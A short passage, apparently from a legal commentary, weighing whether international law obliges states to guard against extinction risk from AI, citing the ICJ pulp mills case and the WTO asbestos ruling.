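- Burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues want AI developers to show that their products are safe before selling them. But in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty in question.

The human rights part also has a gap, because human rights treaties mostly give a state duties towards people under its own jurisdiction, while a duty to prevent extinction would be owed to everyone on Earth.

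Even a court that accepted the whole argument would settle little about policy. A duty of care doesn't determine whether a government should license models, require audits or ban a line of research, and the United Nations wording covers only cost-effective measures. A state could plausibly claim that it had met its duty by testing models and exchanging information with other governments. The International Court of Justice also can't rule against a state that hasn't accepted its jurisdiction in some form.

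The weaker reading of precaution, which permits action without requiring it, may be more useful in practice. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted imports of a risky AI product could try the same defence if an exporting country complained.
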